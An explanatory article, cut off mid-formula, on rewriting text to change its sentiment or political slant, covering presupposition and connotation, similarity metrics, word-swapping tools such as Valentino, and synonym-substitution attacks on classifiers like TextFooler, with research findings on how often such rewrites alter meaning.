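# Rewriting Text to Change Its Sentiment or Political Slant, and the Risk of Changing Its Meaning

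## What does it mean to change a text's slant but keep its content?

Text style transfer is a field of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers build software that changes one property of a text, such as its formality, politeness or mood, while keeping the rest of its meaning. They have also worked on political slant, which is wording or selection that favours one political side. Early systems learned each property from large collections of labelled text. Today a large language model (LLM), which has learned from huge amounts of text and writes on instruction, will attempt the same job after a one-line request.

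Here is an invented sentence of local news in four versions:

- Original: The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to stop propping up the Harbour Street shelter.
- More positive: The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to free up the money it spends on the Harbour Street shelter.
- More partisan: The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to rip away the Harbour Street shelter's lifeline.
- Neutralised: The city council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to end its funding of the Harbour Street shelter.

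All four versions report the same council, day, vote count and shelter, and the same decision to stop funding the shelter. A reporter who sat through the meeting could defend any of them on those points. But "propping up" and "lifeline" both suggest that the shelter can't survive on its own, "rip away" implies that the council is in the wrong, and "free up" hints that the money could be better spent elsewhere. The neutralised version suggests none of this. Anyone who builds or judges a rewriting tool has to decide whether the shelter's dependence on the council is part of the content or part of the slant.

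### Attribute and content

The attribute is the property that the rewriter wants to change, such as sentiment (positive or negative) or political slant (left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral). Many linguists would not call a switch from negative to positive a change of style, because it affects meaning. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) acknowledge this in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* and use "attribute" as a broader term that includes sentiment. The overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) explains that, in practice, researchers in the field identify a style with whatever distinguishes a labelled collection of texts, so "right-leaning" roughly means "resembles text that somebody labelled right-leaning".

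*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) defines content as everything in a text that is unrelated to the attribute being changed. Content preservation is the requirement that the rewrite keep this content. A system that makes a text more positive but also changes its place names has preserved content poorly.

That definition works well for place names but poorly for "lifeline", which expresses both an attitude and a factual claim. Mir and colleagues acknowledge that they assume style words and content words can be told apart, and other researchers doubt that the two can be separated at all. In their survey, *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2022) mark certain styles as "on the fence" because changing them loses substantial content.

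### What a sentence asserts, presupposes, implies and connotes

Philosophers of language use more precise terms than "content." An assertion is what the writer puts forward as true, here that the council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to end the payments. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. For example, a 6–3 vote to end the payments entails that somebody voted against ending them.

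Entailment is too weak a test for a rewrite because it runs in only one direction. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about a person in an orange shirt reaching up entails that a person is reaching up, though the second statement omits the shirt. Write F(T) for the set of facts that a text T expresses. Then T₁ entails T₂ when F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁), whereas full preservation needs F(T₁) = F(T₂). A version of the council story without the vote count would pass the one-way test, even though it wouldn't tell readers that three members objected.

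A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that trigger one, including "stop", "know" and definite descriptions such as "the Prime Minister". For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test is to negate the sentence, since presuppositions typically survive negation and ordinary entailments do not. "The council did not vote to rip away the shelter's lifeline" no longer reports a vote, but it still presupposes that the shelter has a lifeline. A reader who answers "no, it didn't" has therefore left the claim of dependence unchallenged. The same test shows that the neutralised version removes the original writer's assumption that the shelter needed propping up, so if the shelter really was failing, the edit deleted a fact.

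Writers also imply things that they neither assert nor presuppose, which philosophers, following H. P. Grice, call implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She means that she isn't going, but she hasn't said so. She is lying if she knows she has no work, but only misleading Alan if she does have to work and plans to go anyway. Conversational implicatures like this one can also be withdrawn. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, yet a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. Likewise, "free up the money" suggests that a better use is waiting, but the writer could add that nobody has plans for the money.

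The boundaries between these categories are blurry. One entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "stop" and "know" as presupposition triggers, while its entry on implicature lists them as triggers of conventional implicature, which comes from the meaning of the word itself. The label matters little for rewriting, because either way the word introduces a claim that a check on assertions alone would miss.

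A word's connotation is the attitude it conveys beyond its effect on whether a sentence is true. The logician Gottlob Frege held that "this dog howled the whole night" and "this cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, and he called the difference colouring. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, argues against the common reading of colouring as private mental associations. In Sander's view, shared usage links "cur" to its extra meaning, so a writer can expect readers to understand it.

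Sander also points out that "A believes that dogs are adorable" and "A believes that curs are adorable" do not seem interchangeable, even if "dog" and "cur" contribute the same thought elsewhere. This matters for news because news copy often reports what people said, claimed or believed. A swap that is harmless in the reporter's own voice may make such a report false.

A single verb can do several of these jobs at once. Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015), in *Connotation Frames*, give the example "x violated y". A writer who uses it casts x as the antagonist and y as the victim, and presupposes that y has value, because only something of value can be violated. Readers also infer that something bad happened to y and that y is unhappy about it. Rashkin and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 common verbs for such implications, with 15 judgements per verb. They also looked at articles from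 30 news sources with known leanings. Right-leaning sources often portrayed Barack Obama as attacking or criticising others, while left-leaning sources portrayed him as the target. Part of that difference must come from which events the outlets chose to report, which a tool that rewrites one sentence at a time cannot change.

### The task as an optimisation problem

With those distinctions in hand, the task has a compact statement:

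$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; P(a' \mid y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, y) \ge \tau$$

Here x is the original text, y is a candidate rewrite, and a′ is the target attribute, such as "positive" or "right-leaning". P(a′ | y) is the probability that y has that attribute, and "arg max" means the y that makes this probability as large as possible. The function sim(x, y) scores how close the two texts are in meaning, and τ is the lowest score allowed. The condition on the right is a semantic constraint, a rule that allows a rewrite only if its meaning is close enough to the original's by some measure.

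P normally comes from an attribute classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether, for instance, a text is positive. *SimpleStyle* (2022) follows the formula fairly directly. It generates several candidates and uses a sentence similarity score and an attribute classifier to pick the best. *SimpleStyle* acknowledges that changing the classifier's prediction need not change the attribute as people perceive it, but reports that a good classifier was a reasonable guide in its human evaluations.

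Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, maximise the probability that a language model assigns to the output, and treat both attribute and similarity as constraints. To make a text formal, for example, they require a classifier to give at least 0.5 probability to "formal". They prefer thresholds to a weighted sum of all the scores because a sum requires an extensive search for good weights, and scores on a small scale can have almost no effect on it. A weighted sum can also miss some of the best compromises between attribute and similarity. These compromises form a curve, and where it bends inward, toward worse scores, no choice of weights will find the points along the bend.

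Raising τ can only remove candidates, so the best attainable P(a′ | y) falls or stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) describes the two extremes. Copying the input unchanged preserves content best but transfers no style, while picking any sentence from a collection in the target style gives the strongest transfer but keeps barely any content. With τ near its maximum, the council sentence is returned unchanged, and with τ near its minimum, the output could be "What a wonderful day". Mir and colleagues measured the trade-off between these extremes in three systems that flipped the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and found that content preservation and naturalness both declined as the change in style grew.

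The formula does not check whether the output reads naturally, so that has to be a separate requirement. Troiano and colleagues require a successful output to show the new attribute, keep the content, and read as if a person wrote it. Pauli and colleagues recount an earlier criticism that, without the last requirement, a system can game the usual scores by adding style words to an otherwise unchanged sentence. For example, "Wonderful, delightful, the city council voted 6–3" would do well on P and on similarity.

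### How software measures "the same meaning"

Everything above leans on sim(x, y), and two ways of computing it recur throughout the field. One uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, and a model learns to produce such lists so that related texts get similar ones. If u and v are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

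It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The other is BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. Researchers designed it to compare machine translations with human ones. In style transfer they often compare the output with the source text instead, so BLEU penalises the changes the rewriter wanted, as Mir and colleagues point out. It is also too lenient on factual errors. A version of the original council sentence that only changes "6–3" to "7–2" is false, but it shares more word sequences with the original than any of the three rewrites does.

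Embeddings can fail in the same way. Adeola gave a small embedding model 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a faithful rewrite in different words, and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The model scored the false near-copy as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 against 0.83. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the comparison hard, and a larger model might do better. But when the false copy scores higher than the faithful rewrite, any threshold τ low enough to admit the rewrite also admits the false copy.

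Pauli and colleagues compared the measures with human ratings of content preservation. On existing collections of system output, the correlation averaged 0.62 for cosine similarity and 0.57 for BLEU. They then built 500 test samples in which some rewrites changed the style heavily but kept the content, while others stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. On these, the correlation dropped to 0.01 for cosine similarity and −0.17 for BLEU. An LLM asked to score each rewrite, given the source and the intended style, reached 0.82. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a measure must take the requested change into account to distinguish wanted differences from errors.

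Their samples also show how much change the human standard can allow. In one source headline, the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian president. In their positive rewrite, which was meant to preserve the content, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch". The claim about ties isn't in the source, so the rewrite fails the two-way test F(T₁) = F(T₂).

### Who rewrites, and for what purpose

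In sentiment change, a′ is a valence, which is how positive or negative a text is. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this from other style transfer because reversing the sentiment usually loses some of the meaning. Changing "horrible" to "marvelous" in a restaurant review, for example, reverses the reviewer's verdict, which was the reason for writing the review. A news article can keep more of its meaning, since it can still report a funding cut with a more positive verb.

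Changing a text's slant means making it favour a different political side, and positive language can favour either side. In a debate over cutting a shelter's funding, "free up the money" is a warm phrase that favours supporters of the cut, but an equally warm sentence about the shelter's work would favour their opponents. A sentiment classifier is therefore a poor substitute for a slant classifier.

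Neutralisation aims to remove a writer's attitude or partisanship, so somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. Wikipedia's standard is its own neutral point of view policy. *WETBench* (2025) treats repairing passages that break this policy as style transfer. It scores content with BLEU, among other metrics, and neutrality with a classifier. Giving the language model more worked examples increased its output's overlap with the reference text but hardly changed the semantic and classifier scores. The model seems to have learned to edit sparingly. In an opinion column, though, even a sparing edit can remove the stance, the position that a text takes on a stated proposition, because a columnist who wrote "lifeline" probably chose the word to express a view.

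Whether a rewrite is acceptable can depend on who is using the software. Authors who rewrite their own text can compare the result with what they meant, which a similarity score cannot measure, and discard it if they wish. When a publisher or platform rewrites someone else's text, the writer's name stays on words they did not choose, and readers will hold the writer responsible for any presupposition the software added.

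A propagandist also wants high similarity, because accurate names, dates and vote counts can make false implications more believable. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) examines a related tactic, rewriting news articles in another tone to evade software that detects fake news. An expert compared originals with their rewrites and found the facts intact in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the tone. The expert found no altered facts in the sample of neutral rewrites. Negative rewrites kept the facts intact least often, mostly because the model had changed quotations from named people to fit the new tone.

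## Does replacing words with near-synonyms keep the meaning?

The simplest rewriting software replaces single words and keeps the sentence structure. It relies on near-synonyms, which share a core meaning but differ in some nuance, such as "slender" and "skinny". Near-synonyms can differ in more than the attitude they express, so swapping them can also change the facts a sentence states.

Near-synonyms usually differ in more than sentiment. Hirst (2003) argues in *Paraphrasing Paraphrased* that true synonyms are rare because languages evolve to give each word its own use. "Intoxicated" and "drunk" differ in formality, "enemy" and "foe" in emphasis, and "blunder" and "slip" in what they denote. Hirst shows a machine-readable entry for words meaning "error", in which "blunder" usually implies stupidity and "slip" implies an accident. A newspaper that changes a minister's "slip" to a "blunder"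 makes the story more negative and also changes the explanation of what went wrong.

Some swaps change the meaning little. One of Hirst's examples is a magazine report about a new subway car capable of "cramming in" 35 extra people, where "carrying" would have been neutral. The facts about the car are the same with either verb. But Hirst also lists the "invasion", "liberation" and "occupation" of Iraq, and a reader who accepts one of those nouns may well reject another as false.

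### A database of near-synonyms

In *Generating More-Positive and More-Negative Text*, Inkpen, Feiguina and Hirst (2005) turned a printed guide to synonyms into a database of 5,425 near-synonyms in 904 groups. They recorded which words were favourable or pejorative and treated the rest as neutral. Some labels are relative to the group. For example, "mistake" counts as favourable because it is milder than "blunder". Their software finds the near-synonyms in a paragraph and replaces each one with the group member that best fits the requested attitude. A statistical ranker then picks the most natural-sounding sentence.

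One test paragraph came from a two-star online review of a tourist cave in Aruba. The positive version changed the cave's "funny smell" to a "funny aroma" and the negative version changed it to a "funny stink", so both still reported a smell. The reviewer, who had a hurt ankle, also wrote that staff had promised "no trouble" on the walk, which the positive version changed to "no exertion". "Exertion" is milder than "trouble", but "no exertion" is a stronger promise, and one the staff never made. Both versions also called the cave a tunnel in one sentence.

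Inkpen and colleagues then tried a second setting that gave some weight to the other nuances of the original words. The positive version changed "aroma" back to "smell", since an aroma is pleasant and this smell came from bats. The negative version no longer used "stink" either. The stricter setting preserved the meaning partly by undoing the change in attitude. Raising the similarity threshold τ produces the same trade-off.

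To test whether readers noticed the shift, Inkpen and colleagues generated a positive and a negative version of each of three paragraphs from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Three judges compared each version with its original. In the nine judgements of positive versions, they saw the intended shift three times, no difference four times and the opposite shift twice. For the negative versions, they saw the intended shift twice, no difference three times and the opposite shift four times. Inkpen and colleagues call the experiment too small to be conclusive. The judges also assessed only attitude, not whether each version kept the original's meaning.

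### Valentino: adding up the valence of words

*Valentino* (Guerini, Strapparava and Stock, 2008) presents a tool that uses numbers instead of favourable and pejorative labels. The user gives it a short sentence and a target valence between −1 and 1. The tool has lists of related terms, each with a valence. *Generating Shifting Sentiment for a Conversational Agent* (Whitehead and Cavedon, 2010) prints part of the list for "man": hunk (0.375), man (0), dude (−0.125) and beau (−0.125).

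The valence of a sentence s is the sum of the valences of its terms:

$$V(s) = \sum_{i} v(w_i)$$

Here v(wᵢ) is the listed valence of the i-th term, so changing "man" to "hunk" raises the total by 0.375. As Whitehead and Cavedon describe the procedure, Valentino goes through the sentence and applies these strategies until the total meets the target:

1. It replaces a word that has only one sense with its dictionary definition.
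2. It looks up the other words under their most frequent senses and substitutes terms from the lists.
3. It exchanges adjectives for stronger or weaker ones, without overshooting the target.
4. It adds, removes or replaces adverbs that strengthen or weaken a verb.

Finally, Valentino restores the grammatical endings. For the input "Bob admitted that John is absolutely the best guy", it produced the following sentences. The last column compares each one with the original.

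| Target | Output | What happens to the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bob wholeheartedly admitted that John is absolutely a superb hunk | John is no longer the best, but he is now good-looking |
| 0.5 | Bob openly admitted that John is highly the redeemingest signor | The praise no longer makes sense |
| 0.0 | Bob admitted that John is highly a well-behaved sir | Only John's manners earn praise |
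| −0.5 | Bob sadly confessed that John is nearly a well-behaved beau | Bob is now sad, and John falls short of good behaviour |
| −1.0 | Bob harshly confessed that John is pretty an acceptable eunuch | John is now a eunuch |

None of the five keeps the claim that John is the best. Several also change what Bob is reported to have said, which a news editor would consider a misquotation.

The tool can do better on easier material. Gardiner and Dras (2012), in *Valence Shifting*, reproduce its versions of "We ate a very good dish", which have "an incredibly delicious dish" in the more positive version and "a good dish" in the less positive one. Removing "very" is safe in one respect, because anyone who ate a very good dish also ate a good one, but the more positive version is a stronger claim than the original.

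### Why the scores push the tool away from synonyms

The way Valentino scores words helps explain the errors in the "Bob" sentences. Its lists come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Its valences come from SentiWordNet, which scores each set for sentiment, so every word in a set gets the same score. Replacing a word with a synonym from its own set therefore leaves the sentence's total unchanged, and Valentino can move the sentence toward its target only by using words from outside the set.

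The tool lists alternatives for a word by following WordNet's links between general and specific terms. Whitehead and Cavedon found "ornament", "structure" and "installation" among the alternatives for "thing". Each is a kind of thing, so replacing "thing" with one of them adds a detail the writer did not give.

Demir (2014), in *Generating Valence Shifted Turkish Sentences*, had the same problem in Turkish. The method gave all synonyms the same polarity, so swapping them could not shift a sentence's sentiment. Instead, it chose replacements using WordNet's looser "similar to" and "also see" relations, and used rules to add and remove adverbs. Fifteen Turkish speakers compared 21 product-review sentences with their rewrites. They agreed unanimously on the intended shift in three pairs, and a majority saw it in eight more. The adverb rules worked better than the word swaps.

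Adding up word scores is a weak way to measure a sentence's attitude. Polanyi and Zaenen, in *Contextual valency shifters*, argue that counting the attitude of individual terms often gives the wrong result, because the surrounding text modifies it. "Not good" is negative although it contains a positive word, and "long-term" makes an illness worse but may make a holiday better. Demir compared the sum rule with the judgments of 24 readers, who classified 20 sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The results differed on 13 sentences. For example, the rule rated as positive a sentence that only described the purpose of a simulation model, which is to help solve a problem.

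### Filtering swaps by context

Whitehead and Cavedon rebuilt the word-swapping part of Valentino and added filters to remove bad substitutions. Their main filter paired the new word with the word on either side of it, and accepted the swap if both two-word sequences occurred in a large collection of text. They tried this first with the British National Corpus and then with a much larger collection of web text from Google.

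One of the two researchers judged every swap in 25 test sentences by hand, counting a swap as acceptable if it was grammatical and kept roughly the same meaning. The web-based filter passed 210 swaps, of which 55 (26%) were acceptable. The researchers' counts imply that 19% of swaps were acceptable before filtering, so the filter improved the odds only slightly.

Of the 155 wrongly accepted swaps, 76 (49%) changed the meaning even though the software used the right sense of the original word. The alternatives to "winner" in "Cash prizes will be offered to the winners", for example, included "sleeper", "upsetter" and "walloper". Another 42 (27%) used the wrong sense of the word, 31 (20%) broke up a fixed phrase or metaphor such as "stepping stone", and six were ungrammatical.

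The 49% figure is probably low for news text, because Whitehead and Cavedon took what they call a fairly liberal view of equivalence, under which all the "Bob" sentences count as more or less the same. An editor who objected to "eunuch" would reject more swaps than they did.

This kind of filter can't do much to preserve meaning, because it tests whether a phrase is normal English. "The minister resigned" and "the minister retired" are both normal, but they report different events. Whitehead and Cavedon also tried a filter that paired words by grammatical links instead of word order, so that "lovely" in "lovely family holidays" was paired with "holidays". It did slightly worse than the simpler filter.

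From about 3,000 rewrites, Whitehead and Cavedon then chose 100 that sounded natural and stayed close to the original meaning, to test whether they had the intended effect. Six native speakers judged whether each rewrite had become more positive or more negative. The answers were compared using a rank correlation, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. The judges agreed with one another modestly, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.42. Their correlations with the software ranged from −0.10 to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from chance. The system therefore often changed the meaning, and when it didn't, it did not reliably change the sentiment as intended.

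### What happens with hand-picked pairs

Gardiner and Dras suspected that earlier systems had failed at too many things at once to show whether the task was possible. So they set the software aside and asked only whether changing one well-chosen word alters how negative a sentence seems.

Gardiner and Dras chose 20 pairs of words in which one was clearly more negative than the other, such as "panic" and "concern". For each pair, they found two sentences in film reviews that contained the more negative word, and made a second version of each with the milder word. Readers recruited online scored both versions from 0 to 10 for negativity and for acceptability, meaning how fluent the English was. The analysis covered 40 readers, after the researchers replaced eight who ignored the instructions or gave unusable scores.

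The versions with the stronger word averaged 6.11 for negativity, and those with the milder word averaged 4.82. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.000003), and the stronger version was rated more negative in all 20 pairs. Acceptability hardly differed, at 6.61 against 6.41. Changing a single word can clearly change the tone of a sentence when a person picks the word.

Gardiner and Dras deliberately did not test whether the meaning survived, because they considered that hard to define for a task that alters part of the meaning on purpose. Their results for individual pairs still suggest that larger drops in negativity came with larger changes in meaning. Negativity fell most when "event" replaced "scandal" (3.1 points) and "anticipate" replaced "dread" (2.7). The difference was only 0.1 between "heartbreaking" and "upsetting", which are much closer in meaning, and 0.5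 between "aggravating" and "irritating". An event need not involve wrongdoing, so much of the softer tone may come from removing the accusation.

News editors should worry more about an exception to this pattern: a swap can remove a text's most important fact while barely changing its tone. Changing "assassination" to "death" reduced negativity by only 0.2 points, but it removed the fact that someone killed the person.

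### Replacing words by embedding

Later systems replaced handmade word lists with embeddings. Much of this work comes from research on adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, an attacker might change a few words in a positive film review so that software classifies it as negative while a human reader still sees praise. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the common procedure. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the specific thresholds that TextFooler, one of the best-known programs of this kind, uses when it follows that procedure.

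The same procedure can change sentiment or slant if the classifier measures that attribute. With x as the original sentence and a′ as the target attribute, it runs as follows:

1. Rank the words by influence. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's probability moves: $I_i = |P(a' \mid x) - P(a' \mid x_{-i})|$, where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word i.
2. Take the most influential word and list its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. TextFooler takes 50.
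3. Remove neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold (0.5 in TextFooler), and those that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and remove it if the new sentence's embedding is too far from the original's. TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity here is 0.878.
5. Keep the candidate that raises P(a′) most, then move on to the next word. Stop when P(a′) reaches the target.

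Programmers call such a method greedy because it takes the best available swap at each word and never revisits the choice. Steps 3 and 4 are the semantic constraints. Preserving the meaning depends entirely on these two steps, because the classifier doesn't check whether a swap is true.

Suppose the aim is to make this sentence more negative: "The council voted to cut the shelter's funding after its director admitted errors in the accounts." The classifier gives it a 0.52 probability of being negative, the target is 0.80, and "errors" is the most influential word. The thresholds below are TextFooler's, but the example and all its other numbers are invented.

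| Candidate | Similarity to "errors" | Similarity of the sentences | P(negative) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistakes | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.55 | Passes |
| erroneous | 0.71 | – | – | Fails: an adjective |
| irregularities | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.71 | Passes |
| fraud | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Passes and reaches the target |
| corrections | 0.44 | – | – | Fails: below 0.5 |

The program chooses "fraud", which turns the sentence into a false report that the director admitted fraud in the accounts. The verb "admitted" makes the error worse, because readers assume that what a person admits is true. The rewrite changes only one of the sixteen words, keeps the grammar and passes every check.

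Raising the first threshold to 0.6 would exclude "fraud", but the best remaining candidate would be "irregularities", which still suggests wrongdoing. Raising it to 0.85 would exclude every candidate, so "errors" would not be replaced.

### Human tests of the constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether rewrites by TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack, preserved the original meaning. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid rewrite. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one TextFooler rewrite, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

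Those texts were film and business reviews, and the programs were meant to flip their sentiment, so part of the lost meaning was the reviewer's verdict. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" might count as a success for such a program, but replacing "ride" with "motorbike" wouldn't.

Morris and colleagues next looked for thresholds that matched human judgement, and had to raise the minimum cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.90 for words and to 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With these settings the ratings rose to about 4, but the program rarely found a rewrite that fooled the classifier. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on single sentences from film reviews. When they removed the word threshold and kept the other checks, success on Yelp rose to 74.6%, so most of the earlier success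 had come from replacement words that were not close enough in meaning to the originals.

Hauser and colleagues tested individual word swaps from four programs that find candidate replacements in different ways. They showed online workers 100 swaps from each program, each with a few surrounding words. The workers rated their agreement that the swap preserved the meaning on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

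| Program | Source of candidates | Average rating (1–7) | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest embeddings | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from a language model | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from a language model | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence constraint of the four, with a minimum similarity of 0.936, but still received the lowest ratings. Both BAE and BERT-Attack use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence. As Hauser and colleagues point out, a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For the verb in "the council ___ the plan", the model may suggest both "approved" and "rejected".

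A rewrite usually contains several swaps, and one bad swap is enough to change its meaning. If each swap is valid with probability p, a rewrite with i swaps is valid with probability about pⁱ. TextFooler's swaps are valid 24% of the time, so a rewrite with two swaps is valid about 6% of the time, and one with three about 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues averaged this probability over the number of words each program actually changed, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the rewrites failed to preserve the meaning. The calculation assumes that swaps are independent, which they aren't. Hauser and colleagues argue that it still understates the failure rate, because people become less forgiving as the changes in a sentence add up.

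These results are much worse than those in the papers that introduced the programs. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. both attribute the difference to the question that earlier evaluators asked. A reader who sees two long texts that differ in a few words will probably call them "similar", even if one of those words reverses the meaning. Anyone who tests a slant-changing tool can avoid the same risk by showing readers the changed words.

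### Why the nearest words are often the wrong ones

An embedding model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. "Rose" and "fell" appear in similar sentences, such as "Prices rose sharply on Tuesday" and "Prices fell sharply on Tuesday", so they get similar lists. So do words that share a topic but differ in meaning, such as "errors" and "fraud" in stories about accounts. The cosine similarity between two lists measures how similarly the words are used, and it is often high even for opposites.

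TextFooler relies on a partial remedy called counter-fitting, which adjusts finished word embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold on these embeddings separates true synonyms from other candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair replacement for "recommend", but "urge" matches a different sense of the word.

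The score for other forms of the same word was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. "Recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than any real synonym is, so a stricter threshold favours changing a word's ending over replacing the word. This helps explain which attacks still worked under the strict settings of Morris and colleagues. In one, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" flipped a sentiment classifier's label. A reader would notice no change in attitude, so such edits are useless to anyone who wants to change how people, and not only software, perceive a text's slant.

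The lists of candidate replacements contain few synonyms. Chiang and Lee classified the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. About 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the same word. They used WordNet as the standard, which is strict because it doesn't list every good replacement, but the human ratings support the same conclusion.

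A program that takes synonyms from WordNet can still change the meaning if it ignores which sense of a word the text uses. PWWS ignores the sense. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 of its swaps in news stories and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, while about 75% came from another of its senses. This fits the test by Hauser and colleagues, where workers' ratings of PWWS were 3.83 when they saw the two words alone and 2.70 when they saw them in context.

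The sentence-level check catches little of this. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news sentences and compared the sentence embeddings before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even replacing words with random common ones left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attackers often set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower. Most sentence encoders, the models that produce these embeddings, never learned to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

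### Better constraints

Chiang and Lee recommend identifying the sense of a word before replacing it, and choosing sentence encoders that react to small changes in meaning, with DiffCSE as one candidate. They also advise developers to test the checks on odd sentences and to have people review the output. An LLM judge, like the one Pauli and colleagues tested, is a newer option.

A tool that accepted only right-sense synonyms would leave most of the words in that test unchanged, because an average of 0.22 such synonyms per list means that at least 78% of the words had none among their 30 nearest neighbours. The tool could take synonyms from WordNet instead, but SentiWordNet gives all the synonyms in a set the same valence, so the tool would still need a way to tell which of them sounds more negative.

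Gardiner and Dras tried one such measure. They assumed that negative words turn up more often in negative film reviews, and compared the distribution p of a word across review ratings with the distribution q of all words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over the rating categories x, and the result is zero when the word is spread across reviews exactly like the average word. The difference between the more negative and the milder word had the same sign in 16 of the 20 pairs, which is promising for a measure that needs no handmade scores. But the pairs included "scandal" and "event", which are much easier to tell apart than the words that a tool limited to true synonyms has to rank.

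## How do trained models change sentiment and political slant?

A program that swaps single words can't restructure a sentence, so it has few options when no good synonym exists. Around 2017, researchers began to train neural networks that write a whole new sentence instead. These networks could cut, add and reorder words, which made it easier to change the sentiment or slant but also to change the facts by mistake. Prompted LLMs have since taken over most of this work, so the scores below, from 2018 and 2021, are for older methods. The disagreement behind those scores, about what a rewrite should keep, still matters because anyone who prompts an LLM has to decide the same thing.

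### Learning without paired examples

A translation program learns from paired sentences, such as an English sentence and its French version. A few collections of paired sentences exist for style. Troiano and colleagues mention Shakespeare's lines with modern English equivalents, and formal and informal versions of answers from a question-and-answer site. Wikipedia's edit history supplies pairs for neutralisation. But newspapers don't print left- and right-leaning versions of the same sentence, and hiring people to write them is expensive.

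Researchers therefore collected two unpaired sets of text and labelled each by its source. In the Yelp collection, reviews with more than three stars are positive, those with fewer than three are negative, and every sentence gets its review's label. "The burger came with fries" would count as positive if the reviewer gave five stars. Labels for political text work the same way, with the politician or news outlet in place of the star rating.

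To make use of such data, researchers typically train the network to restore sentences. The network receives a stripped-down version c(x) of a sentence x, together with the sentence's own label v, and learns to reproduce the original:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,v)} \log p_\theta\big(x \mid c(x), v\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. After training, the user supplies the opposite label. The training data contains no correct answers to that request, so the result depends heavily on c(x). If c(x) retains traces of the old attribute, the new label may have no effect. If c(x) leaves out too much, the network has to fill in the rest with made-up content.

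Several early systems used adversarial training to remove the attribute from c(x). One network produced c(x), a second was trained to predict the label from it, and the first was trained to make those predictions fail. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, found that the first network could often make the second fail without removing the attribute. Other outputs lost the content, as when one adversarial system turned a complaint about "slow and lazy service" into "we went down and we were a good, friendly food".

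### Deleting the marked words

Li and colleagues proposed something simpler. They observed that a few phrases often carry a sentence's sentiment, and that a program can find those phrases by counting. For a phrase u of up to four words and an attribute v, the score is

$$s(u, v) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(u, D_v) + \lambda}{\sum_{v' \neq v} \mathrm{count}(u, D_{v'}) + \lambda}$$

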